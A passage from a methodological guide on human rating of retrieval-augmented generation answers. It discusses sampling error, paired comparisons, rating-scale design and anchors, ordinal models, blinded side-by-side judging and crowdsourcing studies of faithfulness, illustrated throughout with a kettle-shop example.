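The other main source of uncertainty, which would remain even with perfect raters, is that 100 answers are only a sample of what the system will produce. Suppose raters judge 90 of them faithful. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or three percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from roughly 84% to 96%. The same system could easily have scored 87% or 93% on another 100 questions.

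If a second system gets 85% on a different 100 questions, the difference is five points. The standard error of that difference, which combines the uncertainty in both scores, is about 4.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 4 points in favour of the second system to 14 in favour of the first, so the result doesn't show which system is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a team would need to rate about 680 answers from each system.

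Rating both systems on the same questions is usually much cheaper. The scores might break down like this:

| | Second system faithful | Second system unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| First system faithful | 84 | 6 |
| First system unfaithful | 1 | 9 |

The totals are still 90 and 85. But the systems got the same verdict on 93 questions, including nine that both got wrong, so luck in the choice of questions affected both scores alike. The verdicts differed on only the other seven questions, and the first system won six of those. The standard error of the difference falls from 4.7 points to 2.6.

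The tool that Fadnis and colleagues built compares two systems with a randomisation test, which estimates how often a gap this large would appear if the systems were interchangeable. For each question, the test randomly swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them as they are, then recalculates the gap. With seven questions on which the scores differ, there are 128 possible combinations, and 16 of them produce a gap of at least five points in either direction. If the systems were interchangeable, a gap this large would therefore occur by luck about one time in eight, so it isn't quite enough to show that they differ.

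If the team doubled the sample to 200 shared questions and the proportions stayed the same, the first system would win 12 of the 14 questions that differed. A gap that large would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. If each system instead answered its own set of 200 questions and received the same scores, the result would still be in doubt, even though the raters would have read just as many answers.

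Testing both systems on the same questions reduces the standard error if they tend to do poorly on the same ones, as they often will if they search the same documents. If their failures are unrelated, using the same questions makes no difference.

Splitting answers into smaller units improves precision less than it seems to. Rehman and colleagues had 383 labelled statements from 90 answers, and statements in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together because they rely on the same passages. Treating them as 383 independent results will probably make the confidence interval too narrow.

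A team that can collect 300 ratings can have one rater judge each of 300 answers or three raters judge each of 100. For a system that is faithful 90% of the time, 300 answers give an interval of about ±3.4 points, and 100 answers give about ±6. Rating more answers is usually better for estimating a system's average, while using three raters is better if the individual verdicts matter. Neither plan removes the effect of a strict or lenient rater. The two ragR raters' verdicts on the policy brief were nearly five points apart, about the same as the gap between the two systems here, so each rater should judge answers from both systems.

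## Rating scales and the wording of labels

Two raters can notice the same small mistake in an answer, yet one gives the answer a 4 and the other a 3. The designer of a rating scale can't do much about how strict or lenient raters are, but chooses the number of points on the scale and how the instructions describe each one.

The usual format is a Likert item, a question with a short, ordered set of answers. *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) traces it to Rensis Likert, who in 1932 offered people five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Strictly, a Likert scale is a group of related items whose answers a researcher adds up or averages, so a single 1-to-5 question about faithfulness is only an item.

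Ratings of RAG answers rarely use agree–disagree wording, and survey research supports this choice. In a review of that research, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, DeCastellarnau (2017) found that people tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Questions that name the quality directly ("How faithful is the answer?") gave better data than questions that ask for agreement ("Do you agree that the answer is faithful?").

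### How many points

Survey researchers mostly advise against very short scales. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises a review which concluded that two or three options convey too little information and more than nine bring no benefit, but that no single number is best for every purpose. Yang and colleagues gave 3,434 school students a career-interest questionnaire in ten formats, from a five-point scale to a continuous line. Reliability generally rose with the number of options. The gains slowed at about seven or eight, although the 101-point scale and the continuous line were the most reliable.

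Those students were reporting their own interests, which may well vary by small degrees. A rater comparing a two-sentence answer with three passages has much less to distinguish, so experiments on text are a better guide.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items, including summaries and chatbot answers, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlations for the average of all 12 raters were 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the correlations for a single rater would be about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. These differ more, but they still don't show that shorter or longer scales are more reliable. The students could also give fractional scores such as 3.5, so the experiment tested the effect of a scale's range more than the effect of the number of choices.

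Earlier comparisons are mixed:

- *GENIE* (2021) compared yes-or-no labels with five points for answers written by a language model. The choice made little difference, though averages of the five-point ratings were slightly steadier from day to day.
- *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) found that raters were least consistent with Likert items and more consistent with continuous scales.
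- *Baby Bear* (2024) found a slider and a short ordered scale the most consistent of several formats for rating the sentiment of reviews.

None of this gives a strong reason to prefer one scale length for rating RAG answers. A sensible limit is the number of points the designer can describe distinctly. For faithfulness, that may be two, since the strict definition is all or nothing, or three if it is useful to record partial support.

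A team that wants more detail can also ask more questions instead of adding points to the scale. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts took an average of 239 seconds to rate a medical answer as a whole and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. Rating only three sentences from each answer took about as long as rating the answer as a whole, with the same agreement as rating every sentence.

### The midpoint and "cannot tell"

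Some qualities range between two opposites, such as dissatisfied and satisfied, with a neutral point in the middle. Others range from none to a lot, and DeCastellarnau notes that these have no neutral point. Faithfulness is of the second kind, so a 3 out of 5 should mean that the answer is partly faithful, but a rater may take an unlabelled 3 to mean "no opinion".

People choose midpoints for other reasons too. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review of a method for surveying experts, mentions people who settle for the first acceptable option and people who don't want to seem negative. It also cites the argument that a popular midpoint is a sign of an unclear question. A four-point scale has no midpoint, but it forces undecided raters to pick a side, and readers of the data can't tell which raters were undecided.

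It is usually better to offer "cannot tell" as a separate choice than to include uncertainty in the scale. Suppose the context contains both P1 (a two-year warranty) and the old page P4 (three years). A rater who gives "two years" a 3 because the passages conflict means something different from a rater who gives a 3 because half the answer is invented. *VeriTrail* (2025) gave raters who checked claims against source material a separate label for conflicting evidence with no clear resolution. Krippendorff's alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one rater reported being unsure, so recording uncertainty also helps to locate labels that need a second look.

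The drawback of offering a label such as "challenging to determine" is that raters can use it to avoid hard cases. Cruz Blandón and colleagues offered this label, and raters chose it for 3.2% of English sentences and 0.2% of French ones. The researchers left those sentences out when testing automatic judges, which probably made the test easier. They removed the label for their larger set of ratings because they preferred a definite answer, even if raters disagreed more.

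*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes a third approach, in which raters tick every option they consider reasonable. For the first sentence of answer C ("Two years, including the heating element"), a rater could tick both "supported", because P1 covers all parts, and "not supported", because P2 excludes limescale damage. A forced choice would lose that information, and "cannot tell" would not record which verdicts the rater had in mind.

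### A bare item and an anchored one

Here is a faithfulness item of a common kind, with words only at the ends:

- How faithful is the answer to the passages? 1 (not at all faithful) to 5 (completely faithful)

Answer C continues with "Return postage is free", which no passage mentions. One rater might give C a 4 because most of it is supported, and another a 3 because one of its two sentences is invented. A third might give it a 1 because they consider any answer with an invented promise unfaithful. All three have noticed the same fault, but the item includes no rule for scoring an answer that combines a supported sentence with an invented one.

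When left to decide for themselves, many people seem to judge a summary's faithfulness by the average of its sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. They had five language models score each sentence separately, then compared the human label with both the average and the lowest of the sentence scores. If people were applying the strict rule, under which one bad sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, the lowest score should match better. The average matched better for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

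The models' own mistakes could produce this pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest score much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person check 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful. The checker confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The original raters had evidently passed many summaries with real errors, although some raters may have missed the errors rather than decided to overlook them.

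An anchored item gives a description for each mark. For the kettle shop, it might read:

Compare each claim in the answer with the passages. Ignore whether the claim is true.

- 5: every claim follows from the passages
- 4: every claim follows, apart from wording that goes slightly too far but wouldn't mislead the customer
- 3: one claim doesn't follow, and it has nothing to do with what the customer asked
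- 2: one claim doesn't follow, and it concerns what the customer asked
- 1: two or more claims don't follow, or none does

If two descriptions fit, choose the lower mark.

C now gets a 3 because of the claim about postage. But a rater who thinks P2 contradicts "including the heating element" will count two bad claims and give it a 1. The item therefore needs another instruction, either to leave missing exceptions to the question about completeness, which gives C a 3, or to reject any claim that an exception in the passages would change, which gives it a 1. The stricter instruction is safer for customers, but either is better than leaving the choice to each rater. A trial on a handful of answers would have shown the ambiguity.

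These anchors suit short answers. A ten-sentence answer with two small errors would also get a 1, so it would be better to have raters judge each sentence of longer answers.

Labelling every point can also keep a scale's colours from influencing answers. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* describes experiments in which the colour of the shading on a web survey's scale changed people's answers. The effect disappeared when every point had a label.

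Raters still disagree when a scale has anchors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of raters scored answers in Korean from 1 to 5 using a written rubric and an example of an answer worth a 5. They gave the same score to 52.2% of answers, differed by one point on 30.7%, and differed by at least two points on the rest, about one answer in six.

### What an average of 1-to-5 ratings assumes

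The numbers on a Likert item are names for ordered categories. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could replace 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. The average would change, however, so taking an average assumes that the steps are equal.

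On the anchored item above, they clearly aren't. The step from 5 to 4 is a bit of loose wording, while the step from 4 to 3 is an invented claim. Suppose raters score 100 answers from each of two systems, X and Y, and someone then recalculates the averages with the step from 3 to 4 counting double (so that the marks become 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6):

| System | Answers given 5 | Answers given 4 | Answers given 3 | Ordinary average | Average with the step from 3 to 4 doubled |
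|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0 | 40 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Y | 10 | 90 | 0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

From the same ratings, X scores better on the ordinary average and Y scores better on the other. A shop would probably prefer Y because it never invented anything, which is obvious from the counts in the table but not from the averages.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some accept averaging several related items into a score and treating that score as an ordinary number. Syiem and Velloso report much wider agreement that a single item shouldn't be treated this way, but researchers often do it anyway. In 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 71 analyses of variance and 84 t-tests on ordered ratings, which assume equal steps between ratings. They found only 10 uses of cumulative link models, which they recommend because they are designed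 for ordered categories.

An ordinal model assumes that raters place each answer on a continuous range of quality and that thresholds divide this range into marks. It estimates the thresholds from the ratings, so the gaps between marks can differ in size. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated comparisons between text-generating systems and found that an ordinal model with 50 items was about as likely to detect a real difference as a standard linear model with 100. They generated the simulated ratings from ordinal models, which gave the ordinal analysis an advantage, but they had fitted those models to real ratings of generated text.

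Related models can also allow for strict raters. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called the many-facet Rasch model. For any two neighbouring marks, such as 3 and 4, it says:

- log-odds of a 4 instead of a 3 = quality of the system − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − height of the threshold between 3 and 4

This keeps a system from looking good just because its rater was lenient, provided that the raters overlap enough for the model to compare them.

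This version uses the same thresholds for everyone, which doesn't suit every rater. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), an Italian expert never gave five stars, even to descriptions written by people, so the five-point scale had only four points in practice for that expert. Such an expert may be no stricter than others about poor work but unwilling to call anything perfect.

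### Why scores bunch at the top

When most answers are good, most ratings are at the top one or two points of the scale, as the faithfulness ratings were in *The Coverage Illusion*. An answer whose claims all follow from the passages gets a 5, so raters cannot give a better answer a higher rating.

A longer scale doesn't necessarily separate systems better. *LENS* (2022), a study of rewriting sentences in simpler language, reports ratings of six sets of rewritten sentences, two by people and four by models. Five of the six averaged between 4.63 and 4.72 for fluency on a 1-to-5 scale, and the same five averaged between about 90 and 94 on a 0-to-100 scale. Nearly all the sentences were fluent, so there was little difference for either scale to measure. Ratings of simplicity were much further apart. Similarly, if nearly all of a team's answers are faithful, the team would learn more from harder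 questions, such as ones whose answers need several passages, than from a longer scale.

Ratings that bunch at the top of the scale are also in the range where raters may agree least. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, raters of Korean answers agreed most often on the lowest score and least often on the highest. People may find it easier to recognise a bad answer than to decide whether a good one is perfect.

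Some designers use more positive labels than negative ones to try to spread out the ratings of good answers. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) used "very poor", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent", which puts "good" in the middle. Two raters were within one point of each other 82.7% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.324. It is easy for raters to be within one point of each other on a five-point scale, especially when few answers get the bottom marks.

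Merging neighbouring marks loses little information if raters don't distinguish between them. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), agreement was generally low, perhaps because raters treated all the positive marks as equivalent and did the same with the negative ones. Merging the marks at each end raised agreement on nearly every quality. The exception was whether a reply corrected the facts, where agreement was already highest and the finer marks may have carried information.

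### From a list of errors to a flow chart

Labels can be categories without numbers, and their wording matters just as much. Cruz Blandón and colleagues went through several versions before their raters agreed on faithfulness. Agreement was very low in the first pilot, in which three raters labelled each sentence of 10 English answers either as supported or with one of seven types of error: contradiction, hallucination, misreferencing, a shift in nuance, opinion stated as fact, wrong reasoning and "other mistake".

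A rater who objects to "including the heating element" in answer C could label the fault as a contradiction of P2, a shift in nuance or wrong reasoning from P1. Two raters who both reject the sentence might therefore choose different labels.

The researchers then cut the list of error types to three: opinion stated as fact, wrong conclusions and "other mistake". Gwet's AC1 was still only 0.45. A shorter list doesn't help much if it has no obvious place for a common error. C's free postage, for instance, is neither an opinion nor really a conclusion, so it would have to go under "other mistake".

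After studying the disagreements and calibrating further, the researchers made four changes:

- Raters followed a flow chart, so they all reasoned through the same steps.
- They could choose "challenging to determine".
- The labels had two levels, with a broad verdict (supported, not supported or challenging to determine) and a specific reason for it.
- The specific reasons had numbers instead of names, because raters could misinterpret the names.

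AC1 for the broad verdict rose to 0.81. The flow chart may account for much of the increase, but the pilots don't isolate its effect because several things changed at once. The discussions between rounds may also have helped, and broad verdicts are easier to agree on than types of error.

In the finished dataset, AC1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across the five languages for the broad verdict, but only from 0.18 in Hindi to 0.63 in English for the specific reason. These figures come from 10 questions per language, or 13 to 31 sentences. English had 13 sentences, and its AC1 of 0.93 for the broad verdict and published Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 are consistent with the three raters all accepting 11 sentences, all rejecting one and splitting on one. If one rater had rejected one of those 11, AC1 would have dropped to 0.86 and kappa to 0.61.

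The larger set is a much better guide. Five raters labelled 226 English sentences from answers to 150 questions. Agreement (AC1) was 0.83 for the broad verdict and 0.41 for the specific reason, so the gap was not due to the small sample.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues also reworded the relevance labels. Raters had first chosen between "must have", "nice to have" and "irrelevant", which required them to guess how much the user would value a sentence. One rater might consider the limescale exception essential, and another a welcome extra. The final labels, "directly answers the question", "adds context to the answer" and "unrelated to the ...", describe how a sentence relates to the question, and the researchers report that agreement rose significantly. AC1 for the three labels was at least 0.91 in every language in the small sample and between 0.79 and 0.97 in the larger set.

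### A questionnaire with twelve anchored items

Mangold and Hoffmann, at Dresden University of Technology, started from Gienapp and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy of qualities that make a generated answer useful. They turned each quality into a five-point item with written anchors at 1, 3 and 5, then tried the draft items on 38 answers that a RAG system had given to researchers asking about papers.

The anchors for a single item were worded inconsistently and didn't all cover the same aspects, so an answer could fit part of one description and part of another. "Logical coherence" and "internal consistency" were hard to tell apart. Some answers were repetitive, but no item covered repetition. The researchers rewrote the items and tested them again on some of the same answers.

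Two raters then used a twelve-item version on four new answers and found more problems. One rater gave low marks for "topical correctness" to answers containing factual errors, although the item asked only whether the answer matched what the user wanted to know. The word "correctness" probably misled the rater. Mangold and Hoffmann renamed the item "user intent correctness", which still contains that word. A rater also asked what "objectively true" meant in the item on factual correctness. An answer could be checked against the source document, common sense or a web search. They dropped that item because another already compared the answer with its source.

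The item that makes this comparison, "external consistency", still has awkward anchors:

- 5: word-by-word consistency, or an absolutely correct summary
- 3: no word-by-word consistency, but the meaning remains the same
- 1: differences in meaning, or hallucinations

A faithful paraphrase could get a 5 because it summarises the source correctly, or a 3 because its wording differs from the source. Answer C would get a 1 because it contains an invented claim. On the neighbouring item, "verifiability", it would get a 3 because only some of its information is in the source. A developer who saw only the 1 would form quite a different impression of C from one who saw only the 3.

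Mangold and Hoffmann report an intraclass correlation of 0.73 between the two raters and call this good reliability, but two raters and four answers provide very little evidence for that. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.91, and only one of the raters had GPT-4o's ratings to consult. The published test has 11 and 11 degrees of freedom, where using the four answers as rows would give 3 and 3, so it is consistent with a calculation that used the twelve items as rows. If so, the 0.73 measures how far the raters agreed about which qualities scored high and which scored low, not whether they agreed about which answers were better. It also applies only to the version tested, because the researchers removed, added and reworded items afterwards.

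## Anonymised side-by-side comparison

A strict rater and a lenient one can disagree on every score and still agree about which answer is better. If one gives kettle answer A a 5 and answer C a 4, and the other gives them a 4 and a 3, both would choose A in a side-by-side comparison. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts judging aesthetic quality, found that the experts differed widely in strictness, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale that ended at 5. Their rankings were somewhat closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

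### Setting up the comparison

To compare the system that wrote A with the system that wrote C, the kettle shop could proceed like this:

1. Remove the systems' names, logos and anything else that openly identifies them.
2. For each question, decide at random which answer appears on the left.
3. Give some of the pairs to other raters with the sides reversed.
4. Ask a separate question for each axis, such as "Which answer addresses the question better?" and "Which answer keeps more closely to the passages?"
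5. Settle in advance whether raters may declare a tie.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why responses need to be placed at random. In its data, which were collected for training language models, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Random placement would have made the second explanation unlikely.

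Randomising which answer appears on which side cancels out a preference for one side only on average, so a single verdict can still depend on position. Having some pairs judged in both orders lets the designer measure the effect. This is easy with an LLM judge. *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (2024) showed a model each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict flipped. A person would probably remember the pair, so the reversed version goes to someone else.

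Separate questions matter because an overall preference can hide a serious fault. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors and inconsistencies had much less influence on people's overall scores than refusals did. In *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (2024), Rackauckas, Câmara and Zavrel compared two versions of a RAG system at the chipmaker Infineon. The version that reworded each question several ways before searching won a tournament judged by a language model. Experts who scored the answers on separate qualities found that version more complete but less precise.

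In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinicians answered five questions about each pair of answers, covering accuracy, usefulness for care, source quality, ease of verification and completeness. A question about faithfulness would give raters more to read. If the two systems retrieved different passages, the rater would have to check each answer against its own set. Giving both systems the same passages, as one of the TREC tasks does, leaves the rater only one set to check.

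Studies differ on whether to allow ties. Wang and colleagues forbade them to stop raters from avoiding a choice, though raters could say that neither response was valid. *RAG-QA Arena* (2024) allowed ties and also recorded one whenever three raters failed to produce a majority. Between 11% and 14% of its comparisons of human-written answers with models' answers were ties.

Forbidding ties is a poor idea when raters compare answers for faithfulness. In the earlier example of two systems answering the same 100 questions, the faithfulness verdicts matched on 93, so those pairs are ties under an all-or-nothing rule. Raters forced to pick a winner would have to judge those pairs on something else, such as how well the answers read.

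### What hiding the names leaves visible

When the systems' names are hidden, raters can't mark an answer up because it comes from a famous company or down because an earlier version disappointed them. How much this matters for human raters is unclear, because the available tests mostly use LLM judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude preferred its own answers 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% with correct labels. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing the names slightly weakened judges' preference for their own model's medical answers. Most of that preference was present with the names hidden, so the judges were probably responding to style.

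Someone who uses a chatbot every day may also recognise its style, such as its opening phrases, its frequent bullet points, or whether it cites sources with bracketed numbers or links. The clinical study displayed both answers in an identical format to prevent this. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers ask scientific questions and vote between answers that two models have written from the same 30 retrieved passages. The models have to write plain text, and another model then makes the formatting consistent. Longer answers were still somewhat more likely to win.

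Standardising the format has drawbacks. If the shop's customers will see bullet points, raters who see plain paragraphs are not judging what customers will read. A model used to tidy an answer could also change a claim, so raters checking faithfulness should check the system's original text. A simple test of the blinding is to ask raters at the end which system they think wrote each answer. If they are right clearly more often than chance, they can recognise the systems even with the names hidden.

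### Turning wins into scores

When there are only two systems, the share of wins is enough. With more, the systems may have faced different opponents, and winning 60% of comparisons with strong systems is better than winning 60% with weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving each system a strength, β, such that:

- probability that system i beats system j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

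The difference in strength between two systems is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If system X wins 60 of 100 comparisons with system Y, the odds are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. On the Elo scale used in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, this is about 70 points. Only differences in strength are meaningful, so analysts fix one system's strength at an arbitrary value.

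Suppose Y also beats system Z by 60 to 40. The strengths of X and Z then differ by 0.81, and the model predicts that X would beat Z 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This prediction assumes that all three systems lie on a single scale of quality. If X beats Y on completeness, Y beats Z on clarity and Z beats X on brevity, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results.

Sixty wins in 100 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The standard error of the log-strength difference is √(1/60 + 1/40), or about 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from almost 0 to about 0.8. If the 100 votes came from five raters judging each of 20 pairs, the result would be even less certain, because votes on the same pair tend to agree.

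The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so the result depends on how the analyst treats them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues count each tie as half a win for each side. If X has 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties, their method gives a count of 70 to 30 and a difference of 0.85. Discarding the ties gives 60 to 20 and a difference of 1.10.

The number of possible pairs rises quickly with the number of items. Ranking 100 passages by comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgements. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) used a sampling procedure that would need fewer than 700. *RAG-QA Arena* compares each system's answer only with a human-written one, so each system needs one comparison per question.

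### What a win leaves out

X could win 60 of 100 comparisons even if all of its answers contained an invented promise, as long as Y's answers were usually worse. Some voting sites therefore let people vote "both are bad" as well as choosing either answer or a tie. Researchers on SciArena chose "both are bad" in 587 of 20,832 votes.

The "both are bad" button brings back the problem of each rater's private standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on unchanged models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots and see their names only after voting. Among 14 pairs of models that visitors often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in who was voting doesn't fully explain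 the increase. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

This is one of the better arguments for comparing answers in pairs. A team that compared 1-to-5 ratings from two different years might conclude that an unchanged system had got worse, and win rates would be less likely to mislead it. But the votes were on general quality. Standards for faithfulness may drift less, because raters check claims against fixed passages.

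A win rate also shows how often one answer is better but not by how much. X might win its 60 comparisons through slightly clearer wording and lose the other 40 because it invented warranty terms. A system that was only slightly better every time would win all 100, and its estimated advantage in the Bradley-Terry model would be infinite.

Asking raters whether an answer is "slightly" or "much" better recovers some of this information, but the "slightly better" verdicts may be unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of personalised chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

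### A study with 420 crowd raters

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest study of paired human judgements made specifically to test methods of evaluating RAG. Its material came from the TREC 2024 RAG track. For each topic, three paid writers used 20 retrieved passages to write answers of about 250 words as a bulleted list, an essay and a news story. GPT-4o received the same instructions and passages.

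For 65 topics, the researchers paired each of the six answers with every other, which made 975 pairs. They added 377 of them again in reverse order, for a total of 1,352. Five raters judged each pair by choosing which answer:

- better answers the query
- is easier to follow
- has a more consistent writing style
- looks at more aspects of the topic
- explains things in more detail
- is clearer about how different views fit together
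- is better overall

The comparison produced 47,320 judgements from 420 raters, who could answer neutrally on every question except the last. Raters earned $5.50 for each questionnaire, which had 15 pairs and took 25 minutes on average. The researchers rejected any questionnaire completed in less than ten minutes. The total cost, including pilots, fees and tax, was $3,673, or about $2.70 per pair for five people to answer all seven questions.

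Agreement was low at first. The researchers then used software called MACE, which infers from the pattern of votes how competent each rater is, and removed roughly the bottom quarter. They also set aside 290 pairs on which the raters had failed to reach a majority for at least four of the seven questions. For comparison, they ran a pilot in which raters judged 47 answers singly on four-point scales. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the seven questions:

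| What people judged | All raters | After removing the least competent |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,352 pairs | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| The 1,062 pairs that raters could tell apart | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| The 290 pairs that they could not | −0.07 | Not reported |
| 47 single answers | Not reported | 0.21 |

Three of the researchers judged 30 of the difficult pairs themselves and reached an alpha of only 0.03. They chose the neutral option more often than the crowd did, so many of these pairs may have had no clearly better answer.

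The raters seem to have distinguished the seven qualities to some extent. Correlations between their verdicts, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.18 (ease of following and number of aspects covered) to 0.57 (number of aspects and amount of detail). If raters had picked a favourite answer and chosen it for all seven qualities, the correlations would have been close to 1. But random errors also lower correlations, so the raters probably distinguished the qualities less well than the correlations suggest.

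GPT-4o judged the pairs that people had seen in both orders, at a cost of $44.70. Its agreement with the combined human verdicts was close to chance, with alphas between 0.00 and 0.16. Its verdicts on different qualities were also much more alike than the raters', which suggests that it formed one general preference. These results cover one 2024 model, which had written half of the answers itself. On SciArena, OpenAI's later model o3 did better but chose the researchers' preferred answer only 65% of the time.

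The raters generally preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the paid writers. In *RAG-QA Arena*, by contrast, people preferred human-written answers to GPT-4's by 59% to 30%, with the rest tied. Its writers worked from documents already known to contain the answer, while GPT-4 had only the five passages the retriever found. A win rate therefore depends on the opponent and the conditions, and neither result shows whether people or models write better answers in general.

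### How strong is the case for pairs?

Gienapp and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs costs more but is substantially more reliable. At the pilot's prices, having people rate all 390 answers one at a time would have cost about $1,700, less than half the cost of comparing pairs. Whether the extra spending improves reliability depends mostly on the difference between 0.41 and 0.21.

Some of the rise from 0.19 to 0.41 is circular, because MACE estimates competence partly from how well a rater's votes match other raters' votes. Removing the raters who match worst will raise agreement even if some of them were careful but had an unusual view. Similar filtering raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 in Wang and colleagues' data, where they kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. Selecting similar verdicts can produce agreement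 even from random answers, since if five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three of them would always match.

Gienapp and colleagues removed whole raters instead of individual votes, which is a much milder filter. They also applied the same correction to the single ratings, so circularity alone can't explain the gap. But the 0.48 isn't comparable to the 0.21, since the researchers chose those pairs because raters agreed about them and didn't select the single answers that way.

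The pilot is also too small to be strong evidence. The payments imply fewer than 20 completed questionnaires, so two or three careless people could have lowered the pilot's alpha considerably, and MACE had little data to identify them. Alpha also depends on how much the items differ, and the 47 single answers may not have varied as clearly as the pairs did. A better test would have the same people score the answers to every question one at a time, convert their scores into preferences, and compare agreement on the same pairs.

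The check for order effects could have missed a preference for one side. If raters favoured one side, those who saw a pair in the same order should agree more with each other than with those who saw it reversed. Mean alpha was 0.18 in one order, 0.20 in the other and 0.18 when the researchers combined them. But by a rough calculation, even if raters had chosen the left-hand answer 60% of the time, the combined figure would have been only about 0.01 lower than the others. Counting how often they chose the left would have been a more direct test. Raters showed no sign of becoming less consistent as they went on, with an alpha of 0.19 for the first seven pairs in a questionnaire and 0.20 for the rest.

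The biggest gap for RAG is that nothing in the study measures faithfulness. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources because both require a close comparison of each answer with its sources. "Better answers the query" is close to answer relevance, and the two questions about coverage are close to completeness. A rater who compared kettle answers A and C on these seven questions could reasonably prefer C for its extra detail about free postage, without learning that the system made it up.

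### Rating and ranking summaries for faithfulness

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tested faithfulness, but on news summaries rather than RAG answers. Full pairwise comparison was too expensive, so the researchers used best-worst scaling, in which raters see several items and pick the best and the worst. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, point out that with four items, these two choices settle five of the six possible pairs. If a rater calls kettle answer A the most faithful and D the least, A ranks above the other three and B and C rank above D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

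Tang and colleagues took 100 articles from each of two news collections, with summaries of each article by four models. Three people judged each set, either rating every summary from 1 to 5 or picking the most and least faithful of the four. The researchers measured agreement on individual summaries with alpha. They also split the judgements into two halves and calculated how closely the models' scores in one half correlated with those in the other:

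| Collection | Method | Alpha | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 1-to-5 rating | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| XSum | 1-to-5 rating | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| XSum | Best and worst | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Ranking was clearly more consistent than rating for CNN/DailyMail, where the four models' average ratings were all between 3.86 and 4.02. For XSum, where models invent more and the averages ran from 2.79 to 3.43, ranking and rating did about equally well. Tang and colleagues infer that ranking helps when the summaries are similar in quality, because it forces raters to look for differences. Extending the rating scale to ten points improved every figure in the table, though the correlation for CNN/DailyMail rose only to 0.51.

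This seems to favour ranking for the many RAG systems whose answers now nearly all score at the top of the scale, as in the CNN/DailyMail case. But ranking forces raters to call one of the four summaries the worst even when all are completely faithful. Raters may consistently choose one because it is vague or leaves something out, and the resulting order would then be reliable but wouldn't measure faithfulness. The correlations also rest on only four models each, so one outlier can change them substantially.

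If a shop wants to know whether its system invents promises, marking each answer pass or fail is more useful than ranking the answers. The team can count the bad answers, and can still compare two systems if both answer the same questions.

### Later evidence from RAG answers

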